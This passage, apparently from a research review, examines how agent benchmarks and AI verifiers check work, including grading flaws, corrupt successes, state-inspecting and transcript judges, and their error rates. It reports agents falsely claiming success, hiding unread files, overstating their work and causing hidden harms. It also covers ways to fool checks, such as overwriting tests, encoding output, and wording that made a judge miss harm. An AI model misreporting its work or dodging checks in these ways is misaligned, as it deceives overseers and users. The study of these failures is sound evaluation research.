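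Every case contained an attack, so these figures don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues count a prohibited attempt as unsafe even if it had no effect, and some of their completion checks test little more than whether a readable file exists. They mark a run as inconclusive if missing records prevent a reliable verdict, but the 68.0% figure is a share of all runs, so an inconclusive run lowers it as much as a safe one.

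### Credit for doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, so the correct result is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies passed all of these tasks. It therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

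The check correctly detected that the database was unchanged, but that did not show that the agent had read the fare rules and refused. Zhu and colleagues found a similar shortcut in another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of shop tasks. In these tasks, the test searched the agent's reply for a piece of database text, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

Their checklist for benchmark developers recommends target states complex enough that trivial or random changes are unlikely to reach them. The target can't be made more complex when the right answer is no change, but a tester could borrow from the capability twins and pair each refund the agent should refuse with one it should grant. The refusal would earn credit only if the agent also issued the refund that was due. The test could also require the reply to give the correct reason, and check for it with a narrow question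 like the one about the quiet room.

### Correct work marked wrong

A check can also fail an agent that did the job properly. In Microsoft's example, a test that requires four tool calls in a fixed order would fail an agent that opened a support ticket first or retried a lookup after a temporary error. *OpenApps* (2025) raises the same objection to rewarding agents for imitating a human demonstration, and instead compares the complete state of the apps with a target state.

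Comparing final states lets the agent complete a task in any way, but the expected state may be wrong. *Benchmark*, Princeton University's page on the original τ-bench airline tasks, reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 tasks. A companion page, also titled *Benchmark*, describes a cleaned set of the remaining 26. The answer keys for the excluded tasks included wrong passenger details and cancellations that the airline's policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy would have failed the tasks that required those cancellations.

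Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out a legitimate alternative. The alternative passed a plain-language assertion about the outcome but failed the database match because the agent had changed the database.

A correct check can also stop working when the environment changes. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

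Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released and accepting every end state that a successful agent could reach. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, says that τ³-bench includes a broad set of user-contributed fixes to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Scores on the 2024 tasks are therefore not comparable with scores on the current ones.

### Side effects the author did not foresee

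Software engineers divide a task's specification into a postcondition, which states what must become true, and a frame condition, which states what must stay the same. Abrich used mutation testing to measure how well two benchmarks enforce each condition. This method introduces an error into a run known to be correct and tests whether the verifier rejects the result. A separate check of the stored data confirms that the error had a real effect.

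The verifiers reliably rejected runs that did not reach the required final state. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. The tests in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, rejected 84 of 93 such runs. Accepting the other nine was harmless because the form's default value was already right.

The tests checked the frame condition less reliably. Abrich repeated the last write in 48 AppWorld tasks from 16 templates. The repeat added nothing to the database in 11 templates. It added data in the other five, and the tests rejected it in three of those and accepted it in two, which cover six tasks. The dinner task is one of the six. Its tests match each new payment request to a coworker but don't count the requests, so they accept two requests to the same person. Real agents also make this mistake. In AppWorld's own baseline runs,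 29 failed runs contained the same payment-request call twice.

WorkArena had a different gap, in that its verifier could miss changes to fields outside the task. A script in the web page sets a flag if the agent changes such a field, but submitting the form loads a new page and the flag can disappear. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra field. Running it after every field caught some of these changes, but not when the extra field was filled in last and was a text box or a link to another record.

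Abrich closed both gaps. In AppWorld, an assertion that counts the new records rejected all six duplicates and still passed the six correct runs. In WorkArena, the fix was a copy of the verifier that keeps the flag outside the page. However, the AppWorld repair covers only the change that prompted it. In one archived run on a task to add songs to a queue, the agent also started the music, and both the original and the repaired tests accepted the run. A closed-world rule would reject it if the diff covered the player's state, but the test writer would then have to list every harmless change that a correct run might make.

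Abrich wrote the errors by hand after reading the verifiers' code, so the counts show that the gaps exist but don't estimate how often agents make such errors. The gaps matter for training as well as testing. Three published training methods compute rewards from AppWorld's tests on a set of tasks that includes the dinner template, where a duplicate payment request would earn the full reward.

Authors can also mistake a sign of an outcome for the outcome. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites, searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause. Zhu and colleagues point out that the command can appear in the log without running. This check raised measured success by 32.5 percentage points. A different flaw in SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs, meant an agent could score 100% without doing any of the work. The tests were in a password-protected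 archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password.

Some researchers try to generate more of the cases that a human author would miss. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to combine types of harm, methods of attack and software environments into 1,600 test cases. For each case, the model writes the starting state and a checking program, which runs as fixed code on the final state and the record of tool calls. This widens the range of harms tested, but each program still checks only for the harm that the model wrote it to detect.

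### The right result by a forbidden procedure

Comparing databases also misses rules broken along the way, as in the telecom runs that Huang examined. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct final state but involves such a violation. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 then acted as a judge, reading each transcript alongside the policy and the expected answer. Their stricter score multiplies the original verdict $U$ by six judgements, each 0 or 1:

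$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

The first two factors after $U$ record whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it described the policy accurately. $I_{ec}$ and $I_{df}$ record whether its claims matched its tool calls and whether the data it reported matched the tool results. The last two record whether it respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. Any single violation reduces the score to 0.

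| Model | Shop, original | Shop, stricter | Airline, original | Airline, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking under the original scoring but lower under the stricter scoring.

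A corrupt success doesn't always involve a forbidden action. Cao and colleagues examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand. Actions that broke policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's. Most of the others were false statements to the customer about policy or data. These can be serious, but issuing a refund without authority is a different problem from issuing a correct refund with a wrong explanation, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The hand check confirmed about 94% to 95% of the cases, but it covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed.

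Fixed programs can enforce some of these rules if they also read the log of tool calls. In *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, written for the software company Salesforce, Banerjee describes CRMAgentBench, which passes a run only if the agent used the right tools and arguments in the right order, reached the right final state, called no forbidden tool and made no unintended change. Requiring an exact order again risks rejecting valid routes. Microsoft leaves the route open except where a task requires or prohibits a particular action. For the refund, a program could require an identity check before the payment call, prohibit any call that reads card numbers, and let the agent do the rest in any order. It is harder to write a fixed rule that checks whether the agent explained the refund policy correctly, because an agent can phrase the same explanation in many ways.

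## How often agents report success that the state contradicts

A state check shows whether the agent did the task, and the agent's last message shows whether it claimed to have done it. Comparing the two over many runs gives a rate of false success. Advani did this with published runs from τ²-bench and AppWorld.

### Shares of failures and shares of runs

The τ²-bench collection contains 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's check passed 8,146 of them and failed 1,730. Advani used a program to sort the failures by the wording of the last message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only the second kind of phrase, and as ambiguous if it contained both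 kinds or neither. A human reader labelled 200 of the false successes and honest failures and agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

Advani reports the results as shares of failures. The last column of this table shows them as shares of all runs, calculated from the same counts.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | about 10% |
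| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | about 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% |

Roughly one airline or shop run in ten ended with a false claim of success, compared with one telecom run in 270. Among failed runs, the share that ended with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it tended to use that reasoning to argue that the action should have worked, rather than to check whether it had.

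The AppWorld labels come from the agents' status field, so they don't depend on wording. Advani kept only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", since the other two wrote "success" whenever they finished. Those two designs failed and stated an outcome in 1,879 runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) they wrote "success". These false successes made up about 41% of the two designs' 3,510 runs and about 71% of their 2,014 claims of success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are now old, and the figures are high partly because these models failed so often.

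### Why AI judges missed them

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the task was done. Advani tried five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 of the τ²-bench runs. Some prompts showed the whole transcript, while others removed the last message, removed everything the agent had said, or asked for a checklist or a step-by-step review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best at separating false successes from real ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 when the last message was removed. Many combinations of judge and prompt were close to 0.5, which is chance. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and none scored above 0.632, so a lack of information doesn't explain much of the failure.

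Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident wording, based on a comparison of false successes and honest failures. In a false success, the agent might claim to have issued a refund when it hadn't, while in an honest failure it would admit that it couldn't. The task is undone in both, so an accurate judge would give both the same verdict, but every judge under every prompt tended to rate the honest failures as more likely to have failed. Advani measured the gap for three judges, and it ranged from 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last message can't be the only cause, though, because removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.576 to 0.640.

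On AppWorld the judges saw a list of the agent's calls, such as a request to read a shopping cart, but not what the calls returned. Their best AUROC was 0.54, and Advani concludes that they took long, complicated sequences as a sign of completion. But this score is weak evidence that the judges performed badly. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the right answer was "no" in all 200 test cases, of which 100 were false successes and 100 were honest failures. A judge that was always right would therefore also score about 0.5.

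### What the text classifiers learned

Advani also trained simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks outside their training data, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where they counted calls. They take about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

These classifiers learn how certain agents tend to write and act when they fail in certain settings, and don't verify anything. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, and vice versa, the best type averaged about 0.70. Training on runs from 2024 and testing on newer ones gave 0.73. Testing on an unfamiliar model in a familiar domain gave a better result, about 0.91. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised one type of classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83, but someone has to check the state to label those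 examples.

Advani's labelling of the τ²-bench runs may also have made them easier to classify. The labelling program excluded "I cannot" from false successes, but a real success may well contain the phrase, since some tasks require the agent to refuse. A classifier can score higher by learning that "I cannot" rules out a false success. Advani tested for this by hiding the 30 most informative terms, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001, and by removing the last message, which still left an AUROC of 0.924. Both tests allowed the same tasks to appear in training and testing, however, so they don't show how well the classifiers would do on new tasks without those terms or that message.

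The AppWorld classifier separates false successes from failures the agent reported, so it predicts whether a failed agent wrote "success" or "fail", which the status field already shows. Its score of 0.95 doesn't measure the difficult task, which is telling a false success from a real one.

Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the published figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. If 45 of every 100 runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10 runs catches only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores higher (0.83 against the judge's 0.64). The classifier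 could be useful for choosing which runs to check, but half of its flags at the 10% setting were false alarms.

### When a second party can see the state

In the telecom tasks, unlike the airline and shop tasks, the simulated customer can use tools to check whether a repair worked. Only 3% of telecom failures were false successes, and 79% were honest failures. An obvious explanation is that when an agent wrongly announces a repair, the customer replies that the fault is still there, and the agent has to correct itself before the conversation ends.

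The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the collection, and its tasks, tools and company rules differ from those of the others. Troubleshooting conversations may also end in phrases that the labelling program doesn't recognise as claims of success. Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis. A proper test would run the same telecom tasks twice, once with the customer able to see the state and once without. Wang's experiments come closer to such a test because they changed only the interface, and false final claims fell when agents could verify the result. But the agent, rather than the customer, did the checking.

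### Scoring the report separately from the work

If every agent must end with a report in a fixed format, nobody has to guess from its wording what it is claiming. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called VIGIL that works this way. An agent moves through a simulated house and must do tasks such as finding an object, opening a refrigerator or saying whether a microwave is open. It sees only what a camera at its position would show, and it gets no signal that an action has worked. To finish, it chooses a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and a program compares this with the simulator's hidden state.

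Each run gets two scores:

$$W = \mathbb{1}[s_T \models G], \qquad B = \mathbb{1}[s_T \models G \ \text{and the report matches}\ s_T]$$

$W$ is 1 if the final state $s_T$ meets the goal $G$, and $B$ is 1 if $W$ is 1 and the agent also reports correctly. An agent that fails scores 0 on both whether or not it reports the failure, so Chen and colleagues count false reports of success separately. They tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks each. The table shows five of them, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

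| Model | $W$ | $B$ | False reports of success | Share of runs that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 225 | 53% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 353 | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 49 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 302 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 650 | 87% |

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, but their $B$ scores are almost 20 points apart. InternVL3.5-38B made few false reports mainly because it made few reports of any kind. In 66% of its runs, it ran out of steps without reporting, sometimes after it had met the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at the tasks but still reported success in about half of the runs where it missed the goal.

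Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of the false reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Either the model misjudged the situation or it used the report to end the run, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

Chen and colleagues then gave agents two extra signals after each action, one for being too far from an object and one for a blocked path. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by about 13 points on both scores. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports of all kinds fell by 23 points, but its $B$ score rose by only 0.9, partly because it more often ended without any report. Qwen3.6-27B's false reports rose by 4 points. Evidently, more feedback doesn't make every agent's reports accurate. However, neither signal showed whether the task was complete, which the telecom customer can find out.

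### Current models and ordinary coding work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6. Most ran in their own developers' commercial coding tools. In each of the five tasks, the model had to review a set of files small enough to read in full, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Reading a file leaves no trace in the final state, so Smyth and colleagues used the transcript to determine which files the model had read. They leniently counted a file as read if the transcript contained even one line found only in that file.

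Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review. That is 36% of all runs. The agent didn't mention the gap in 27.5% of incomplete runs and disclosed it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 disclosed the gap at the highest rate, in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 3 of 78. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim but usually didn't mention the files it had skipped.

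Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Telling agents to share the work among subagents (agents that they start themselves) produced more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, agents concealed this in their reports at least 83% of the time with every model tested.

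The tasks behind these rates were deliberately demanding, because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, much as in the analysis by Lang and colleagues, but they didn't test this. The newest models may be somewhat better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had completed a task.

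*AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build and modify other agents, compares claims with logs, state and output files. In 13 of the 33 modification runs that delivered an agent, the delivered agent made at least one claim that the evidence contradicted. In one building task, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

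The best estimate for everyday work comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared each of 435 reports from developers' real sessions with the transcript up to that point. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the transcript contradicted or didn't support. These include errors other than false success, such as a miscounted list. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents took back after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different place from the one the developer was waiting on. A reviewer who looked only at the tests would have missed the mistake.

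Developers seem to miss many of these claims, or let them go. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for problems that developers had raised and found 16,118. Agents misreporting their own work made up 22.58% of the problems, or about 3,640, which came from at most 18% of the sessions. Yang and colleagues checked one report per session in part of the same data and found a bad claim in 37% of the reports. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting makes up a growing share of problems, though problems overall are becoming less frequent.

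Current models are better at catching such claims than the judges Advani tested. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and its transcript and asked for unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they had it check each claim in turn, with guidance on common kinds of error, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The correct labels in this test also came from the transcripts, and Yang and colleagues left out claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the transcripts. GPT-6 Astra can therefore find most contradictions that a transcript contains, but it would still miss a refund that failed after the last tool call.

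## AI verifiers that inspect the environment themselves

An AI judge that can query the shop's database could find a refund that failed after the last tool call. The judge would get the customer's request and a read-only login. It would write down what should be true if the agent had done the work, such as one refund of £40 for order 1042 and a resolved ticket. It would also list possible signs of harm, such as a cancelled subscription or a refund on someone else's order. Then it would run queries to find out which of these are true.

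The list is much like the assertions in a state check, but a model writes it after the agent's run and can add to it while inspecting the environment. Nobody has to foresee that an agent might cancel a coffee subscription, because the verifier may find the cancellation in the customer's account. But the verifier can misread the task, look in the wrong table or stop too early, and it may reach a different verdict if it runs again.

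Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, built a verifier of this kind to look for harm. In their version for desktop agents, the verifier must submit a plan of possible violations before it can use the tools that return evidence. It then marks each possible violation as confirmed, ruled out or impossible to determine, and gives a verdict. They say earlier verifiers of this kind judged only whether a task was complete. They count AJ-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of AI judges that interact with the environment, among these and cite it as evidence that such judges improve when they are allowed more interaction.

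### A check before the agent can finish

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) puts a completion verifier, called the finish gate, inside the harness of an agent that does office work on a desktop computer. The harness runs the gate as a separate check when the agent tries to finish. The gate is given the user's instruction word for word and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, its plan, its reasons for stopping or the expected answer. It has to find the file or application data that the task names, and must reject the run if the only evidence is in a side file that the agent made. After a rejection, the agent tries to fix the fault, for up to three rounds. The harness stops the gate from editing files with the editor but leaves it a command line, so the gate isn't strictly read-only.

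In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the verification gate read the calendar's own store and found only eight. A verifier that relied on the agent's copy would have accepted the run.

Yang and colleagues tested the system with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 108 long desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0. The agent reached the gate in 105 of them, and the benchmark's own grader then scored the results.

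| Gate's final verdict | Task fully done | Task not fully done |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |

The gate rejected only one good run, but it accepted 68 of the 76 that fell short. About 28% of the runs that reached it were fully correct, compared with 29% of those it accepted, so acceptance was almost no evidence of success. The gate was more useful as a prompt to try again. It sent 28 runs back at least once, and six of those ended in success. With the gate switched off, the agent completed 23.1% of the tasks instead of 26.9%, a difference of four tasks.

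Most of the bad runs that the gate accepted had a wrong value in the right place. If the agent misreads an instruction and enters the wrong figure in a spreadsheet, the gate may misread the instruction the same way and work out the same figure. Hiding the agent's account from the gate doesn't prevent this, because both models start from the same task and source files. Yang and colleagues conclude that without the right answers, a verifier of this kind can check structure but can't settle whether values are correct, though one of their own examples suggests that it sometimes can. In that example, the gate rechecked the status of 40 sales leads against the source records and found one that the agent had taken from an out-of-date record. Yang and colleagues also judge that a structural check could have caught 14 of the faults the gate missed.

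### Verifying from screenshots

A verifier can't always access the underlying data. When an agent shops on Amazon, for example, the results are stored in Amazon's database, which an outside verifier can't query, so the best available evidence may be what appeared on the screen. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such tasks, the Universal Verifier, which reads the screenshots, the list of the agent's actions and the final answer.

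The system first writes a scoring guide from the task alone, so that it can't tailor the criteria to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. It scores the run both with and without the screenshots, because a claim that looks sound in the text may be invented if the screenshots don't support it. In one run, an agent reported that a model improved a captioning score by 6.2%, but the figure on the page it had read was 2.8%.

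A separate pass looks for side effects that the guide doesn't cover. One user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part on two sites. The agent also added the part to the cart, and the pass caught it. This pass can find only side effects that appear in the screenshots or the list of actions. Rosset and colleagues measured agreement on whole runs, so their results don't show what share of side effects the pass catches.

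The Universal Verifier's judgements of success agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 on 140 runs and 0.58 on another 106, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of human labellers agreed at 0.57 on the second set. The verifier passed only 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs in each. An older screenshot judge, from WebVoyager, passed 45% and 60% of the failed runs. Giving that judge the same model as the Universal Verifier cut these rates to 10% and 28%, but it then rejected 44% of the successful runs in the first set. Much of the Universal Verifier's advantage therefore seems to come from how it selects and examines the evidence.

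The finish gate passed 89% of the unsuccessful runs it saw, which looks far worse, but its job may have been harder. The Universal Verifier was judging web tasks by Fara-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of Claude Opus 4.8 on long office tasks. The human labellers also worked from recordings of the runs, so agreement with them doesn't test whether the verifier catches errors that a recording doesn't show. For example, a screenshot of a spreadsheet total doesn't show whether the cell contains the formula the user asked for or a typed number. Checking this carefully also takes many model calls, 65 for a run with 47 screenshots.

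### The same model with different evidence

Setia and colleagues gave the same AI model the transcript, the environment state or both to find out how much harm each source of evidence reveals. The transcript judge received the task, the agent's tool calls and its final message in a single model call. The state judge had read-only tools and never saw the transcript. All the judges used the same definition of harm.

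The runs came from three environments:

- **OS-Harm:** 150 recorded runs of a desktop agent, of which human labellers had marked 61 unsafe. They cover deliberate misuse, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and the agent's own mistakes. The "state" here consists of the recorded screens and the original files, not a live machine.
- **Filesystem:** 45 runs of an agent with a command line, in tasks such as stealing data or recording keystrokes. A separate check with administrator access confirmed harm in 44.
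- **Browser:** 75 runs involving stolen passwords, stolen card details or damage to the user's stored data. A similar check confirmed harm in 22.

The filesystem and browser tasks came from DecodingTrust-Arena, an existing test suite. Setia and colleagues wrote variants that led the agent to cause the same harm in a different way, such as by copying a stolen file to another folder. The table covers the 127 real harms on which both single-source judges gave a verdict.

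| Which judge caught the harm | Filesystem | Browser | OS-Harm | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 28 | 5 | 33 | 66 |
| State judge only | 11 | 16 | 6 | 33 |
| Transcript judge only | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harms and the transcript judge 60%. At least one of them caught 86%.

Some harms were clear from either source. In seven filesystem runs, the agent encoded the file it was writing, which defeated the test suite's fixed check every time. Both judges recognised six of the seven runs as harmful.

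In most of the 33 cases that only the state judge caught, the agent's steps looked like ordinary work. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The transcript recorded that it had saved a card, but only the stored data showed the swap. In two filesystem runs, copying private files looked routine just because the destination folder had changed.

Eight of the ten harms that only the transcript judge caught were in OS-Harm, where the agent followed a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. Three of these eight were prompt injections, which count as unsafe if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, even if doing so has no effect. The transcript judge caught all 12 prompt injections in OS-Harm, and the state judge caught nine. One of the other two harms, both filesystem cases, may be a labelling error. The suspicious network settings in that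 run appear to have been there before the agent started, so the state judge was probably right to report no harm.

Both judges missed 18 harms. One came from a keystroke-recording task whose effect had not yet happened when the state judge checked. In another, the agent deleted some documents. The state judge had no copy from before the run, so it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. The transcript judge didn't flag the delete command, although it was in the transcript. A third judge, which had both the transcript and the final state, caught these two harms.

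The totals depend heavily on the mix of runs. The state judge caught 95% of the browser harms and the transcript judge caught 23%, but in OS-Harm the state judge caught 64% and the transcript judge 67%. The OS-Harm gap means little, because the transcript judge caught 57% of the harms in one half of that set and 77% in the other. The filesystem and browser sets also count only harms that changed the state, which favours a judge that inspects it. OS-Harm's labels came from the recorded runs, which may favour the transcript judge.

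The transcript judge answered in one call, while the state judge could investigate over many, so some of the state judge's advantage may come from doing more work rather than from having different evidence. Each judge still caught harms that the other missed, and in several of the examples, the evidence of the missed harm appeared only in the other judge's source.

### Why one judge with both sources looked less

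When Setia and colleagues gave one judge everything on the 150 OS-Harm runs, this combined judge made an average of 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. It made 7.4 calls that gathered evidence, compared with the state judge's 18.5, a difference too consistent to be chance. Both judges had the same budget, but the combined judge used less of it. Setia and colleagues' explanation is that a verifier stops gathering evidence when it already has an account of what happened.

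A difference in tools may explain part of this drop. On OS-Harm, the combined judge had a tool that could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen text for one step in a single call, while the state judge's tool returned only the screen text. In the other two environments, both judges had the same tools and the drop was smaller, from 9.8 steps to 7.3 in the browser and from 5.8 to 5.0 in the filesystem.

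A verifier that inspects the environment less can miss harm. In one payment-card run, the state judge found the harm, but the same verifier reported none when it also had the transcript. Overall, though, this combined judge did no worse than the state judge. It caught 42 of the 61 harms in OS-Harm and 40 of the 44 in the filesystem, while the state judge caught 39 in each. The paper's abstract says the combined judge missed more harms, but in the detailed results this is true only in the browser, where it missed two and the state judge missed one.

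Setia and colleagues base their case for separate judges on a different comparison, between the combined judge and a rule that counts a run as harmful if either the transcript judge or the state judge flags it. On OS-Harm, the rule caught 47 harms, five more than the combined judge, and raised 15 false alarms, compared with the combined judge's 14. It caught only one more harm than the combined judge in the filesystem and one more in the browser, and the researchers do not rely on those margins.

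### What a second verdict costs

Flagging a run when either judge reports harm catches at least as many harms as using one judge, but it also raises at least as many false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript judge wrongly flagged six, the state judge 14, and at least one of them 15. Adding the state judge to the transcript judge thus raised the false alarm rate from 7% to 17%. At those rates, about 1,730 of the shop's 9,900 sound refunds would be wrongly flagged, up from about 690.

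The state judge also failed to reach a verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs, all of them harmless, usually because it kept repeating the same query until the harness stopped it. It raised no false alarms in the browser, but it gave a verdict on only 27 harmless runs there. Setia and colleagues think better software could reduce false alarms, for example by requiring the judge to tie every suspected harm to something specific it had observed.

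With an inexpensive DeepSeek model, the state judge cost about 3.6 cents and took two and a half minutes per OS-Harm run, while the combined judge cost 2.1 cents and took just over a minute and a half. With GPT-4.1, the state judge cost 51 cents and the combined judge cost 27 cents. Keeping separate verdicts from the state judge and the transcript judge costs as much as the state judge plus the transcript judge's single call.

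Comparing the two verdicts also shows where the judges disagree. They disagreed on 24 of the 147 OS-Harm runs both had judged, and 14 of those 24 were harmful, so a person who reviewed only these runs would find real harm more than half the time. The judges were still wrong on 15% of the 123 runs where they agreed, compared with a 20% error rate for the either-judge verdict across all 147. Most of the errors on those 123 runs were harms both judges had missed, so agreement is weak grounds for skipping review when a mistake would be serious.

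### Instructions that sound authorised

The wording of the user's instructions might sway a transcript judge, as confident closing messages do. Setia and colleagues tested this with two file-copying tasks. In each, the agent ran the same harmful command with the same result, but the surrounding instructions varied. One version asked for a short confirmation that the work was complete. Another also said that the agent was in an isolated lab, under a lead security engineer, and should assume every instruction was authorised.

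The transcript judge caught the harm in four of six runs without the authorising language and in one of six with it. This is suggestive, but the sample is too small to establish an effect. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 24% of the time. On one of the tasks, the judge caught the harm in all three runs without the language and in none with it, but even that gap would appear by chance about 10% of the time. The agent also sometimes added commands to check its own work, so the transcripts differed in more than the wording.

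The judge's stated reasons give mixed support. In 27 of its 31 misses across the filesystem and browser runs, it used words suggesting that the action was authorised, requested or routine. Words suggesting that the agent had followed instructions appeared in 52% of the misses but in only one of the 35 correct catches. But words about authorisation were as common in the catches as in the misses. These are keyword counts, and nobody checked by hand whether the judge had relied on those ideas.

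The state judge caught all six harms under every version of the instructions, and so did the combined judge, even though it also saw the transcript. In this small test, letting the judge inspect the files was enough protection without also hiding the agent's account from it.

### Fixed rules combined with an AI judge

A design that needs less computation checks the state with fixed rules and uses an AI judge only for what rules can't express. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) does this for agents that operate Android phones. At each step, it computes a hash of the size, owner and modification time of system files, so it can detect any change to these even if nothing appears on the screen. It also searches the screen text for sensitive words and for patterns such as card numbers. A separate AI judge reads the screenshots and the agent's actions, and the system flags a run if either part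 finds a problem.

They tested the hybrid, which adds rules to a screenshot judge, on 204 runs, half of them unsafe. They reported F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe runs flagged with the share of flags that are correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the screenshot judge scored 57.1 alone and 73.0 with the rules added. With five other models, the hybrid scored between 63.9 and 66.9, which is weak because a system that flagged every run would score 66.7. In a separate comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, requiring both the judge and the rules to agree before flagging removed some false alarms but lowered the score from 70.2 to 52.8.

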